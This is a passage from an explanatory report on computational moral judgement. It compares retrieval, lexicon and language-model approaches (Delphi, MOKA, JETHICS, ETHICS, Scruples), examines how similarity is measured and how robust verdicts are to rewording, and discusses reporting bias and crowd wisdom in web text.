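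Delphi's most laughable answers had disappeared by version 1.0.4, though Allen and Karlan still found its output ridiculous. Developers can correct a trained model by training it further, but they can't trace an answer, such as Delphi's objection to the potatoes, to the judgements that caused it. With retrieved examples, Rzepka and Araki could read the sentences found for "preventing conception" and see that they were about pets.

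Delphi also had trouble with unlawful acts. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Jiang and her co-authors gave the example of running a red light, which should never be excused just because the driver is in a hurry. An emergency might excuse it, as hungry children might excuse stealing money, and it is less clear what a machine should answer in such cases.

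In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness, and describe the workers as mainly educated white Americans. They now argue for combining judgements learned from people with rules imposed from above. John Rawls similarly changed his method, which started from people's judgements of cases and later also used principles of justice to correct them. A model that has learned that saving a child excuses killing a bear may also excuse exploding a nuclear bomb to save one's child, which is one of the paper's examples. A rule could prevent this.

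### Retrieving labelled scenarios

*MOKA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines training with retrieval to find the moral content of events in American news, which seldom uses openly moral language. In one example, the Supreme Court invalidates a law that governed same-sex couples. A program that relied on the word "invalidated" alone might classify the event as harm because the word sounds negative, but for the couples the ruling meant fairness and care.

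The system uses a fairly small language model, Flan-T5-large, and several collections of labelled scenarios taken from Delphi's training data, *Social Chemistry 101* and ETHICS. One entry is "enjoying your life with your family", with the label "morally good". Retrieval takes four steps:

1. The model's encoder computes an embedding of every stored scenario in advance.
2. When a news passage arrives, the same encoder computes its embedding.
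3. The program finds the three scenarios whose embeddings have the highest dot product with that of the passage. The dot product multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the results.
4. It attaches these scenarios and their labels to the passage, and the model reads everything together.

Like CANDLE's search, this can find a scenario that shares no words with the query, but it always returns something, relevant or not.

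A model trained this way could copy the retrieved labels. To discourage that, Zhang and colleagues sometimes hide the label of one retrieved scenario during training and have the model predict it. They also give the model a memory of 891 moral words, with embeddings computed from over 300,000 dictionary example sentences.

One test was to name an event's moral foundation, such as care or fairness. The table gives F-scores, multiplied by 100, for the researchers' own collection of news events and for eMFD, an older news corpus.

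| System | Own news events | eMFD |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words from moral lexicons | 45.8 | 33.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no examples | 41.2 | 31.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, with examples | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 63.6 | 28.7 |
| Flan-T5, trained for the task | 62.0 | 25.4 |
| Flan-T5 with moral words | 64.0 | 28.5 |
| Flan-T5 with *Social Chemistry* scenarios, no hidden labels | 62.2 | 32.4 |
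| Flan-T5 with *Social Chemistry* scenarios, hidden labels | 64.1 | 32.5 |
| Flan-T5 with moral words and *Social Chemistry* scenarios | 65.3 | 33.7 |

Using both kinds of knowledge raised Flan-T5's score by 3.3 points on the researchers' own events and by 8.3 on eMFD. The best version of MOKA on eMFD, which used scenarios about duties from ETHICS, scored 34.3. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 35% improvement, which is correct relative to Flan-T5's 25.4. But counting moral words, the best simple method, scored 33.0, so the gain over it was only 1.3 points. Word counting had by far the lowest accuracy on eMFD, however, at 52.0% against 71.1% for the best version of MOKA, so its high F-score doesn't make it better overall.

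Hiding labels helped with the *Social Chemistry* scenarios on the researchers' own events, but it lowered the score from 63.7 to 62.3 with Delphi's scenarios and from 62.5 to 62.2 with those about duties. Combining all the collections into one larger store didn't improve performance.

In a harder test, the systems had to name who acted, who was affected and which virtue or vice the event expressed. The F-score for the virtue or vice rose from 53.8 for plain Flan-T5 to 58.2 for the best version of MOKA. Identifying the people improved much less. The best version scored 49.5 for naming agents exactly, compared with 49.2 for a standard event-extraction program. Zhang and colleagues suggest that moral examples contain no information about who took part in a news event. This limits moral judgement, because the same outcome can count for or against an act depending on who it happens to.

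These results don't show how much of the gain came from retrieval. The versions that retrieved scenarios were also trained further on the same scenarios, and the published comparison adds both at once. The extra training might have produced most of the improvement by itself, as Delphi's results suggest it could. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to train a model on the scenarios and then test it with and without retrieval.

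Retrieval has another advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model with a separate store can show where its information came from. If the model misjudges a passage about a court ruling, a developer who sees that it retrieved three scenarios about broken promises has a clue to what went wrong, though the model may not have used any of them.

### Word lists against language models

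In his 2022 grant report, Rzepka compared lexicons with a language model at classifying sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) in several languages. The model worked zero-shot, meaning it had seen no labelled examples of the task. He found the lexicons more precise but conceded that their recall was low.

The report doesn't name the zero-shot models or give their scores, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. The tests date from 2022 or earlier, and they measured sentiment rather than moral judgement. The result fits how lexicons work, since a program that answers only when it finds a listed word will skip many difficult cases, but it is weak evidence about how the models of 2026 would perform.

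In a paper presented at a 2022 symposium, Rzepka and Araki also compared zero-shot ethical classification with and without automatically generated consequences. The comparison bears on the central claim of their theory, that outcomes determine how people judge an act. If the claim is right, adding a likely outcome to "stealing money", such as an arrest, should make a model's verdict more accurate. But if the model already takes likely outcomes into account, the addition should make little difference, and a wrong outcome could make the verdict less accurate. The grant report lists the paper without its results or the models it used. The group expressed doubts about the models of that time in the title of a 2021 workshop paper, *Current Language Models Might Not Be Suitable For Reverse Engineering Moral Wisdom of Crowds*.

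In other experiments, Rzepka compared how well different methods could predict the danger in sentences that paid online workers had completed, and BERT did best. He also used a knowledge base and web text to filter the details that BERT suggested, and concluded that they can partly control what a language model produces. Web text has a smaller role here than in the original method, because the model supplies the common sense and the text helps to reject its stranger suggestions.

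### A Japanese test

The Hokkaido group's early results are for Japanese, but most moral datasets are in English. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) provides a Japanese test with 77,896 examples. Online workers wrote and labelled the examples. Three or four others then voted on whether each label was right, and the researchers dropped examples with split votes. In one category, the task is to judge whether an act, such as throwing a stone into a shrine's donation box, is acceptable. The other categories draw on philosophical ideas of duty, justice, virtue and well-being.

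The strongest model Takeshita and Rzepka tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each prompt included eight solved examples. GPT-4o judged 94.3% of the common-sense acts correctly but averaged only 0.713 over all categories, and they conclude that there is still relatively large room for improvement.

The average is low partly because of the scoring. For duty, justice and virtue, a model judges related sentences in groups and gets credit only if it judges every sentence in a group correctly. The scores for random guessing, 0.063 and 0.031, imply groups of four and five sentences. If mistakes are independent, the share of single sentences judged correctly is the *n*th root of *s*, where *s* is the score for groups of *n* sentences. The last column below shows this share.

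| Category | Sentences judged together | GPT-4o's score | Implied share of correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense morality | 1 | 0.943 | 94% |
| Well-being (which of two situations is happier) | 1 | 0.934 | 93% |
| Duties of a role | 4 | 0.876 | 97% |
| What somebody deserves | 4 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Reasons for special treatment | 4 | 0.532 | 85% |
| Reasons for refusing a request | 4 | 0.532 | 85% |
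| Virtues and vices | 5 | 0.445 | 85% |

Mistakes may cluster in difficult groups, which would lower the true shares, but GPT-4o was probably still right about most sentences even where its score looks poor. The strict scoring is useful because it exposes a model that accepts every reason for refusing a request, good or bad.

Additional training on Japanese text raised the accuracy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model in judging common-sense acts from 80.4% to 87.2%. The lexicon program agreed with Japanese judges 85% of the time, but on different acts and with different judges, so these figures don't show which method is better.

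GPT-4o's mistakes are more informative than its average. It rated it acceptable to sing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, which the Japanese workers considered unacceptable. It also rated it acceptable to cook garlic for a daughter's lunch before her date. But it rated it unacceptable to go shopping in midsummer without leaving a child in the car, or to recommend sweet and sour pork to a colleague with a shrimp allergy, though both acts are harmless. GPT-4o seems to have reacted to the mention of a child in a hot car and of an allergy, much as a keyword program reacts to "kill".

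### Would retrieval still help?

To test whether retrieval helps a current model, researchers would have to give it the same moral queries three times: without examples, with random examples, and with the most similar examples from a store. The random examples are a control, because any solved examples show a model what form its answers should take, as they probably did for GPT-3. Only an improvement over random examples would show that the similarity of the retrieved examples helps.

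None of the studies discussed so far measures what retrieval adds to a current model. In the JETHICS results, every model had eight examples, so there are no scores without examples for comparison. MOKA used a small model from before 2024 and combined retrieval with extra training. Retrieved customs helped GPT-3 with quizzes about culture, but they raised the average accuracy of twelve smaller models by little more than one percentage point at best. These figures cannot be applied to the models of 2026, which may already know more of the customs or make better use of retrieved material.

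Retrieval could help with some of GPT-4o's mistakes but make others worse. If the database included the rule that a graduation is a solemn occasion in Japan, an embedding search would probably find it for the *Anpanman* query. But the stored scenarios closest to "recommending sweet and sour pork to a colleague with a shrimp allergy" would probably be about serving people food they are allergic to, all labeled "unacceptable". They would reinforce the mistake, because sweet and sour pork contains no shrimp and the embeddings may barely reflect that difference.

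## When two situations count as morally alike

Most people would condemn someone who takes a stranger's car for fun but excuse someone who takes a stranger's car to drive an injured person to hospital. A program that judges acts by comparing them with similar ones therefore shouldn't use either case as a guide to the other. A better comparison for the hospital trip would be borrowing a neighbour's van without asking, to rush a bleeding child to a clinic, even though the two descriptions share no important words. The program needs a test of similarity that groups the two rescues together and separates them from the joyride.

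### Four tests of likeness

The table shows what four such tests would probably find.

| Test | Joyride and hospital trip | Hospital trip and neighbour's van |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | alike | unrelated |
| Same outcomes | different, given enough text | alike, given enough text |
| Same structure of roles and reasons | different | alike |
| Closeness in an embedding | close | close |

Without small words such as "a" and "to", the joyride has four words (take, stranger, car, fun) and the hospital trip has seven (take, stranger, car, drive, injured, person, hospital). They share three of their eight different words, an overlap of about 0.38. The overlap between the two rescues is 0. A test of shared words therefore gets both comparisons wrong.

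Outcome profiles like those from the Hokkaido lexicons should do better, because people are likely to mention anger and arrest after a joyride, and relief and thanks after a rescue. But outcomes depend partly on luck. If the passenger dies on the way, the rescue's profile fills with grief and starts to resemble that of a crime. If the police never catch the joyrider, the only account of the ride may come from the joyrider, who enjoyed it. Few people have blogged about taking a stranger's car in an emergency, so the program may also find nothing to compare.

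A structural comparison like SIROCCO's gives each person a role. Both cases have a taker and an owner who did not consent, but only the hospital trip involves somebody in danger, whom the taker is trying to keep safe. This is close to how most people would explain the difference. However, whoever encodes the case may leave out that an ambulance had already arrived or that the driver had caused the injury. The reasons may also be too general, as some were in Truth-Teller. "Avoiding harm" covers the hospital trip, but also taking a car to fetch aspirin for a headache.

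An embedding search like MOKA's should find the other rescue despite the different wording. It will probably find the joyride too, since it also involves taking a stranger's car, and the distance between two embeddings doesn't show which similarities matter morally. The embedding may barely change if the driver takes the injured person away from the hospital instead of towards it.

### A comparison on short descriptions

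Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) compared several of these ideas in *Contextualized moral inference*, keeping everything else the same. They took short descriptions of behaviour from three psychology studies and had programs assign each one to a moral category, such as loyalty or fairness. They represented each description in five ways and tried four classifiers. One classifier, the nearest-neighbour method, finds the five stored descriptions closest to a new description and uses their categories to choose its category, which is nearly what a retrieval program does. The table gives the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method.

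| What represents the description | 500 behaviours | 132 moral violations | 69 video descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole sentence | 46.2% | 51.7% | 38.2% |
| Average of its word embeddings | 14.0% | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Embedding of its main verb | 27.5% | 30.2% | 41.4% |
| Distance of its words from moral word lists | 11.0% | 38.1% | 31.7% |
| Emotional ratings of its words | 9.4% | 15.2% | 31.7% |

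Whole-sentence embeddings were clearly best on the two larger sets. On the smallest set, the main verb did slightly better, by only about two descriptions. Several other classifiers scored exactly 37.95% on that set despite using quite different representations, which suggests that they always chose the most common category. If so, the whole-sentence embedding did no better there than always choosing that category.

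The best version of the whole-sentence method still made mistakes with negation. For example, it chose "charitable" as the label for refusing to serve somebody who isn't well dressed. It also classified a man cheating his family out of their money under fairness instead of loyalty, although that answer is easy to defend.

The results favour embeddings over word-based tests, but they don't cover the other two tests. The emotional ratings measure how pleasant or exciting a description's words are, not what followed the act. None of the five representations records who did what to whom. Xie and colleagues also measured whether a program found the right category, but two acts in the same category can differ greatly in how bad they are.

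### Learning the weather instead of the tanks

Luke Muehlhauser makes a more general objection in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a page from 2013 or earlier on the risks of superintelligent machines. He cites Rzepka and Araki's 2005 paper as one of several proposals in which people rate thousands of cases and a machine works out the moral principles behind the ratings. The description doesn't fit that paper well, because Rzepka and Araki wanted to count what people had already written. But the objection applies to any program that relies on similar cases.

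Muehlhauser tells a story about researchers who train a program to recognise camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photos of tanks and 100 of trees, train the program on half of them, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. But it does badly on new photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. Muehlhauser concludes that a trustworthy machine needs a detailed model of how people make moral judgements, and that surface similarities between cases are not enough.

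The story may never have happened. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky retells it in *Magical Categories* and says he never found an original source. But moral datasets do contain similar coincidences. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They also took short descriptions of acts from post titles, paired them at random, and had five online workers choose the less ethical act in each pair. Some verbs appeared significantly more often on one side of these choices.

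| Main verb | In the more ethical act | In the less ethical act | Share in the less ethical act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordering | 31 | 3 | 9% |
| wanting | 3,762 | 2,846 | 43% |
| lying | 48 | 132 | 73% |
| visiting | 22 | 64 | 74% |
| ruining | 18 | 92 | 84% |

By this count, visiting is as likely as lying to be the less ethical choice. Presumably something else was wrong with many of these visits, or with the decision not to make them. Each act could appear in two pairs, so the 86 appearances may come from as few as 43 acts. A program that learned from verbs alone would still have learned to rate visiting as unethical, much as the tank program learned to go by the weather. It would also misjudge many lies, since lying was the more ethical choice in more than a quarter of its pairs.

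Defenders of learning from examples can reply that more context and more examples narrow the gap. Lourie and colleagues provide evidence on context. The table gives F-scores averaged over the possible answers. The last row shows the score of an ideal judge who knows exactly what share of people would give each answer but still cannot match every label, because people disagree.

| | Pairs of short acts | Full anecdotes |
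|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier using words and phrases | 0.643 | 0.192 |
| Best version of RoBERTa, a language model | 0.783 | 0.305 |
| People | 0.804 | 0.490 |
| Ideal judge | 0.846 | 0.707 |

On the short acts, a model that processed the whole phrase came close to human performance. On full anecdotes it was still far behind, and Lourie and colleagues suggest that it had more trouble understanding complicated stories than making basic moral judgements. So more context helps only if the program can identify which details matter. These results are for models from 2020, and current models follow long stories much better.

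*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi was more robust to small contextual changes than models trained on the ETHICS benchmark. Delphi was trained on about 1.7 million judgements, while ETHICS contains about 130,000 examples. But Delphi was also much larger than most of the models it outperformed, so the larger dataset may not explain its robustness.

### Small changes that reverse a verdict

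The ETHICS benchmark itself tests models on such changes. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had online workers write groups of sentences that differ in only a few words. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. As in JETHICS, a model gets credit in most categories only if it judges every sentence in a group correctly, so it can't succeed by reacting to the words the sentences share.

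Pairs like these are especially hard for a program that copies the verdict of the nearest stored example. If one version is stored and the other is the query, the nearest example will probably be the stored version, which has the opposite verdict.

Hendrycks and colleagues also made a Hard Test by filtering the questions to reduce superficial cues to the answer. The next table shows accuracy on everyday moral judgements, where guessing would give 50%.

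| Model | Test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 73.3% | 66.0% |

BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on ETHICS, lost 38 and 27 points. GPT-3 lost only seven and had the highest score on the Hard Test. One would expect this if the smaller models had learned the dataset's accidental cues during training. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, because this kind of filtering keeps questions that trained models tend to get wrong. GPT-4o's score for common-sense acts in JETHICS, the Japanese counterpart, suggests that models have improved a lot since then.

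GPT-4o did worse on some of the grouped questions in JETHICS, and human disagreement can explain only part of that. Takeshita and Rzepka measured how far the people who checked the labels agreed, using kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.61 for excuses for refusing a request and 0.78 for reasons for special treatment, yet GPT-4o scored equally badly in both categories. People may find the excuses hard to judge, but they agreed fairly well about special treatment, so the model seems to have missed distinctions there that people could see.

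Rzepka studied the same problem by looking at danger. He thought that existing knowledge graphs were not good enough for small changes in context, and he wanted a test for household robots that would still require broad background knowledge. Odd completions, like the wrestlers and dungeons his language model produced, can badly mislead a similarity search. If a program adds a wrestler to "hitting somebody", it will compare the query with a sport in which hitting is allowed.

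Rzepka's 21,592 safe and dangerous sentences avoid this because people completed them. He describes the collection as the first on how changes of context affect the detection of danger. Scoring the safe and dangerous versions of a sentence together, as ETHICS does with its groups, would be a stricter test of whether a program notices the change than scoring each danger prediction separately.

### Missing what matters, reacting to what doesn't

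A good judge's verdict should depend on the meaning of a situation rather than its wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' moral judgments change when the meaning does. They took 30 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5's judgments were known to be close to people's, and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in each. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The table compares their average ratings with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

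| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

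On average, the changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the altered scenarios correlated at 0.99 with its ratings of the originals, compared with 0.54 for people. Ratings from Meta's Llama 3.1 moved by 1.18 points, and those from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. Neither model's ratings changed in quite the same way as people's.

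Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar text instead of similar meaning. The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is strong, but a test of four older models can't support such a broad conclusion. Many of the altered sentences are very odd, and people may have misread some of them too. For example, they gave helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection an average rating of +1.76.

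Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested for the opposite failure in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 dilemmas that people had posted on the same Reddit forum in early 2025. Another model rewrote each one in 11 ways meant to preserve the central conflict. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged who was at fault. The researchers also varied the instructions on a smaller sample.

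| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| Remarks that favour or blame the narrator | 10.8% |
| Point of view, such as a retelling in the third person | 24.3% |
| The model explains first and then gives its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

The researchers regard the 7.5% as mostly noise, because the models also gave inconsistent answers on 8.3% of the unedited dilemmas. But the 8.3% counts dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas each edited dilemma had only one run, which has fewer chances to differ. Depending on how evenly a model's answers are split, a single run would differ from the majority on between a third and two thirds of the non-unanimous dilemmas, or about 3% to 6% of all dilemmas. Since this is less than 7.5%,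 trivial edits seem to have a small effect of their own.

The effect of point of view is much larger, but it isn't clearly a mistake. A listener may reasonably trust a neutral account more than one from someone with an interest in the outcome, and the researchers did not test whether people's verdicts also change. They describe the instructions as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another. If the instructions did differ, they may have caused some of the changes.

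In one example, a man wrote that he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. When he instead ended by claiming that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. This switch is harder to excuse because he had done the same thing in both versions.

Such reversals were most common in unclear cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, since changes to the instructions altered 19.4% of their verdicts.

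More reassuringly, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models after paraphrasing 262 questions. The questions test whether a model puts a living being first, for example when rain starts falling on both a watercolour painting and a dog in a waterproof coat. The researchers kept only paraphrases that passed strict checks for equivalent meaning, and warn that other kinds of rewording may still have an effect.

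Stability under rewording can be misleading by itself. GPT-4o-mini would probably look very stable in a test of trivial edits, because its output hardly changed even when an edit reversed the meaning. Researchers need to test the same model with both kinds of edit, which none of these three studies did.

### Changing only the measure of similarity

The same two kinds of change could show which test of likeness finds the most useful examples. Researchers would have to keep the queries and the stored examples the same and vary only the similarity measure, much as Xie and colleagues varied only the representation. The experiment could work as follows:

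1. Choose several hundred situations for the store and another few hundred as queries. Write two more versions of each query, one with the same meaning in different words and one in which a small change reverses the verdict.
2. Have each of the four measures retrieve three stored situations for every version. Add three random ones for comparison.
3. Ask people who don't know which measure retrieved a situation to rate how relevant it is to the query.

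The best measure would retrieve the most relevant examples on average. It should also retrieve mostly the same examples after a harmless rewording and different ones after a reversal. The test set needs to be fairly large, because in a set of 69 descriptions, the size of the smallest one Xie and colleagues used, one description changes the accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

The two measures that Xie and colleagues left out need special care. Two people should encode the roles and reasons independently, to show how much the results depend on the encoder. The outcome measure will find no text for many queries, and these should count as failures. Otherwise the measure could look accurate by answering only the easy queries, as the 2012 blog program did.

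The harmless and reversing edits should also be about the same size. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares 73 moral pairs, such as lying to save innocent lives and lying to save one's public face, with pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste and knowledge. The two situations in a moral pair differ by 4.2 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and those in a comparison pair by 7.7. A model might react more strongly to the comparison pairs just because more of the text has changed.

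The raters' idea of relevance may depend on who they are. *Morality in The Mundane* (2022) analysed the reasons commenters gave for their verdicts on 51,803 posts from the Reddit forum. The reasons varied with the topic, the gender of the person who posted and the commenters' other interests. Commenters who were active in art and music forums expressed more worry and concern than those who followed news and politics. Men and women may post about different conflicts, so the gender differences don't prove that commenters judge them by different standards. But the experiment should recruit raters from several groups and report their ratings separately, in case one measure suits only one group.

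Embeddings may well score best on average relevance and still retrieve the joyride when given the hospital trip. If so, a program could use them to find candidates, then choose among them by comparing roles and reasons, much as SIROCCO's slow pass checks what its fast pass found.

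## Whether the web crowd is a reliable and rightful judge

Better matching won't help a program if the statements it retrieves misrepresent how acts turn out. Even if the statements accurately describe what people experience and approve of, a robot may not be justified in acting on them.

### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), show how much reporting bias can make what people write differ from what happens. They use phrase counts that Google took from about a trillion words of web text around 2006.

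| Phrase | Count | Compared with | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 | 3.9 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 | 15.4 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 | 6.3 |
| won the Academy Award | 15,098 | nominated for the Academy Award | 4,551 | 3.3 |

Gordon and Van Durme explain that writers leave out what readers already know and prefer to tell them what is interesting, so text may mention murder more often than breathing, and winning a race more often than losing one. This is a problem for a program that searches for consequences, because the more certain a result is, the less reason people have to mention it. For example, people rarely write that they paid for a book and then owned it. This may be one reason the Hokkaido program found no outcomes for "killing a president".

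The bias can favour good news as well as bad. People write more about being late than being on time, but also more about winning than losing. The size of the bias also varies, as the crash figures below show. The last column is newly calculated.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions of such crashes | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
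| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions cover crashes from many years and countries, so the ratios are rough. Even so, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. A program that counted mentions would rate flying as more dangerous than riding a motorcycle, although motorcycles crash about 650 times as often per mile as planes.

Repetition is also weaker evidence than the Hokkaido group assumed when it treated frequent statements as the safest. Gordon and Van Durme cite an evaluation of 480 general claims that the program Knext had extracted from text. Raters found claims more acceptable if they occurred at least twice than if they occurred only once, but further repetition made hardly any difference.

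### How the bias changes a verdict

Suppose that an act goes badly 10% of the time, and that people are ten times as likely to write about a bad outcome as about a good one. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 go badly and 900 go well. If people write about half of the bad cases and 5% of the good ones, the web will contain 50 bad reports and 45 good ones, so about 53% of the reports are negative. In general, if *p* is the true share of bad outcomes and *r* is how many times likelier people are to report them, then

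negative share of reports = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

With the 2015 program's limits of 40% and 60%, this act should come out as moral. It becomes ambiguous once *r* exceeds 6 and immoral once *r* exceeds 13.5.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose that a kind of deceit harms somebody 80% of the time, but successful deceivers are ten times as likely to write about it as people who were harmed. Only 0.8 / (0.8 + 2), or about 29%, of the reports will then be negative, and the program will classify the deceit as moral. Collecting more blogs will not help, because the estimate will settle on 29% rather than 80%.

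If researchers knew *r* for each act, they could correct the share, but they would need real-world frequencies to calculate *r*. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that reveal what the writer expected. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that people usually get hurt in such crashes. Likewise, "he stole money but wasn't arrested" implies that thieves can expect arrest. The 2015 Hokkaido program ignores such sentences because it skips any sentence with a negation next to a lexicon word. Keeping them would add some evidence, but probably not much, since earlier attempts to collect such sentences found them too rare.

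### Language models and the text they write

A language model might overcome reporting bias by combining indirect clues, because it can learn that people breathe even if no text says so. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used US statistics to estimate how often events happen in a person's life, then compared these figures with estimates from Google's phrase counts and from the models. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The phrase counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77.

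The models did better than the phrase counts on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse on breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's score for a word isn't meant to be a frequency, so the comparison is somewhat harsh.

They also had models continue short descriptions. After "The man received a parking ticket. As a result," one model wrote that he had to pay for the ticket, while two versions of GPT-2 sometimes wrote that he was arrested. A program that judged acts by these generated consequences would treat a parking offence as a crime. When the models had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects, the best was right 61% of the time, only six percentage points better than always giving the more common answer. Adding sentences about disappointed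 expectations lowered the scores of four of the five models, partly because they handled negation badly. The results show how a model can pick up and amplify reporting bias, but all of these models date from 2018 and 2019, so the results don't show how much of that bias remains in the models of 2026.

Language models now also write some of the text on the web, and a program that counts search results may count this text as people's testimony. If the models still exaggerate rare events, their text will strengthen the bias they learned. A thousand pages written by one model are also closer to one person's testimony than to a thousand people's. The Hokkaido group's blog corpus avoids this problem because the group was already using it in 2012, but its opinions are now well over ten years old.

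### Who writes

Even if everybody reported their experiences faithfully, the people who write online might not resemble the population. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 publications on morality in language technology. Thirty-two of them used data from Twitter and nine used data from Reddit. Only 33 named the language they studied, and about three quarters of those studied English. Only four of the 92 covered more than one language. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) points out that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population.

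An unrepresentative sample can reverse the program's verdict. Suppose that 25% of younger people and 85% of older people disapprove of an act. If younger people write 80% of the blogs, only 37% of the opinions in the corpus will be negative, and the program will classify the act as moral. But if younger people make up only 40% of the population, 61% of people disapprove, and the program should classify the act as immoral. Pollsters correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to under-represented groups. A program can't do this with anonymous blogs unless it can work out the writers' ages.

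Rzepka and Araki see anonymity as an advantage because Japanese bloggers seem to state their opinions openly. They also expect a machine with access to millions of experiences to become a less biased judge than a person. People, they say, get their ideas of other countries largely from sensational media. But bloggers read the same media, so the program will find those exaggerations in their posts. Game reviews also distort the results, and may be why the program associated "killing 3 people" with joy.

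Averaging across cultures causes a further problem. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi correctly labelled greeting with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but wrongly labelled it as okay in Qatar. It also labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. Delphi learned mostly from American judgements and seems to default to them when it lacks data on local customs. Searching text in the local language should help here, though the Chinese and English versions of the Hokkaido group's system matched people's judgements less often than the Japanese version did.

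### When a crowd is likely to be right

Rzepka and Araki cite James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), which sets out four conditions for a wise crowd. Blogs meet these conditions only in part.

| Condition | What it requires | How far blogs meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | people have different information and views | many writers, but some groups write far more than others |
| Independence | people do not simply follow one another | many comment on the same news or repeat popular opinions |
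| Decentralisation | people draw on their own local knowledge | personal blogs do this well |
| Aggregation | some method combines the separate judgements | the program counts words, which can misrepresent the writers |

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows why independence matters. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of *n* voters independently chooses the correct one with probability *p*. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

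C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*.

| Independent voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The majority of a large group is thus almost always right if each voter is right slightly more often than wrong, and almost always wrong if the reverse is true. Shared influences weaken both effects. If 101 bloggers copy their opinions from five independent columnists in roughly equal numbers, the majority is right only 68% of the time at *p* = 0.6, the same as for five independent voters. At *p* = 0.4, copying raises the majority's chance of being right from 2% to 32%.

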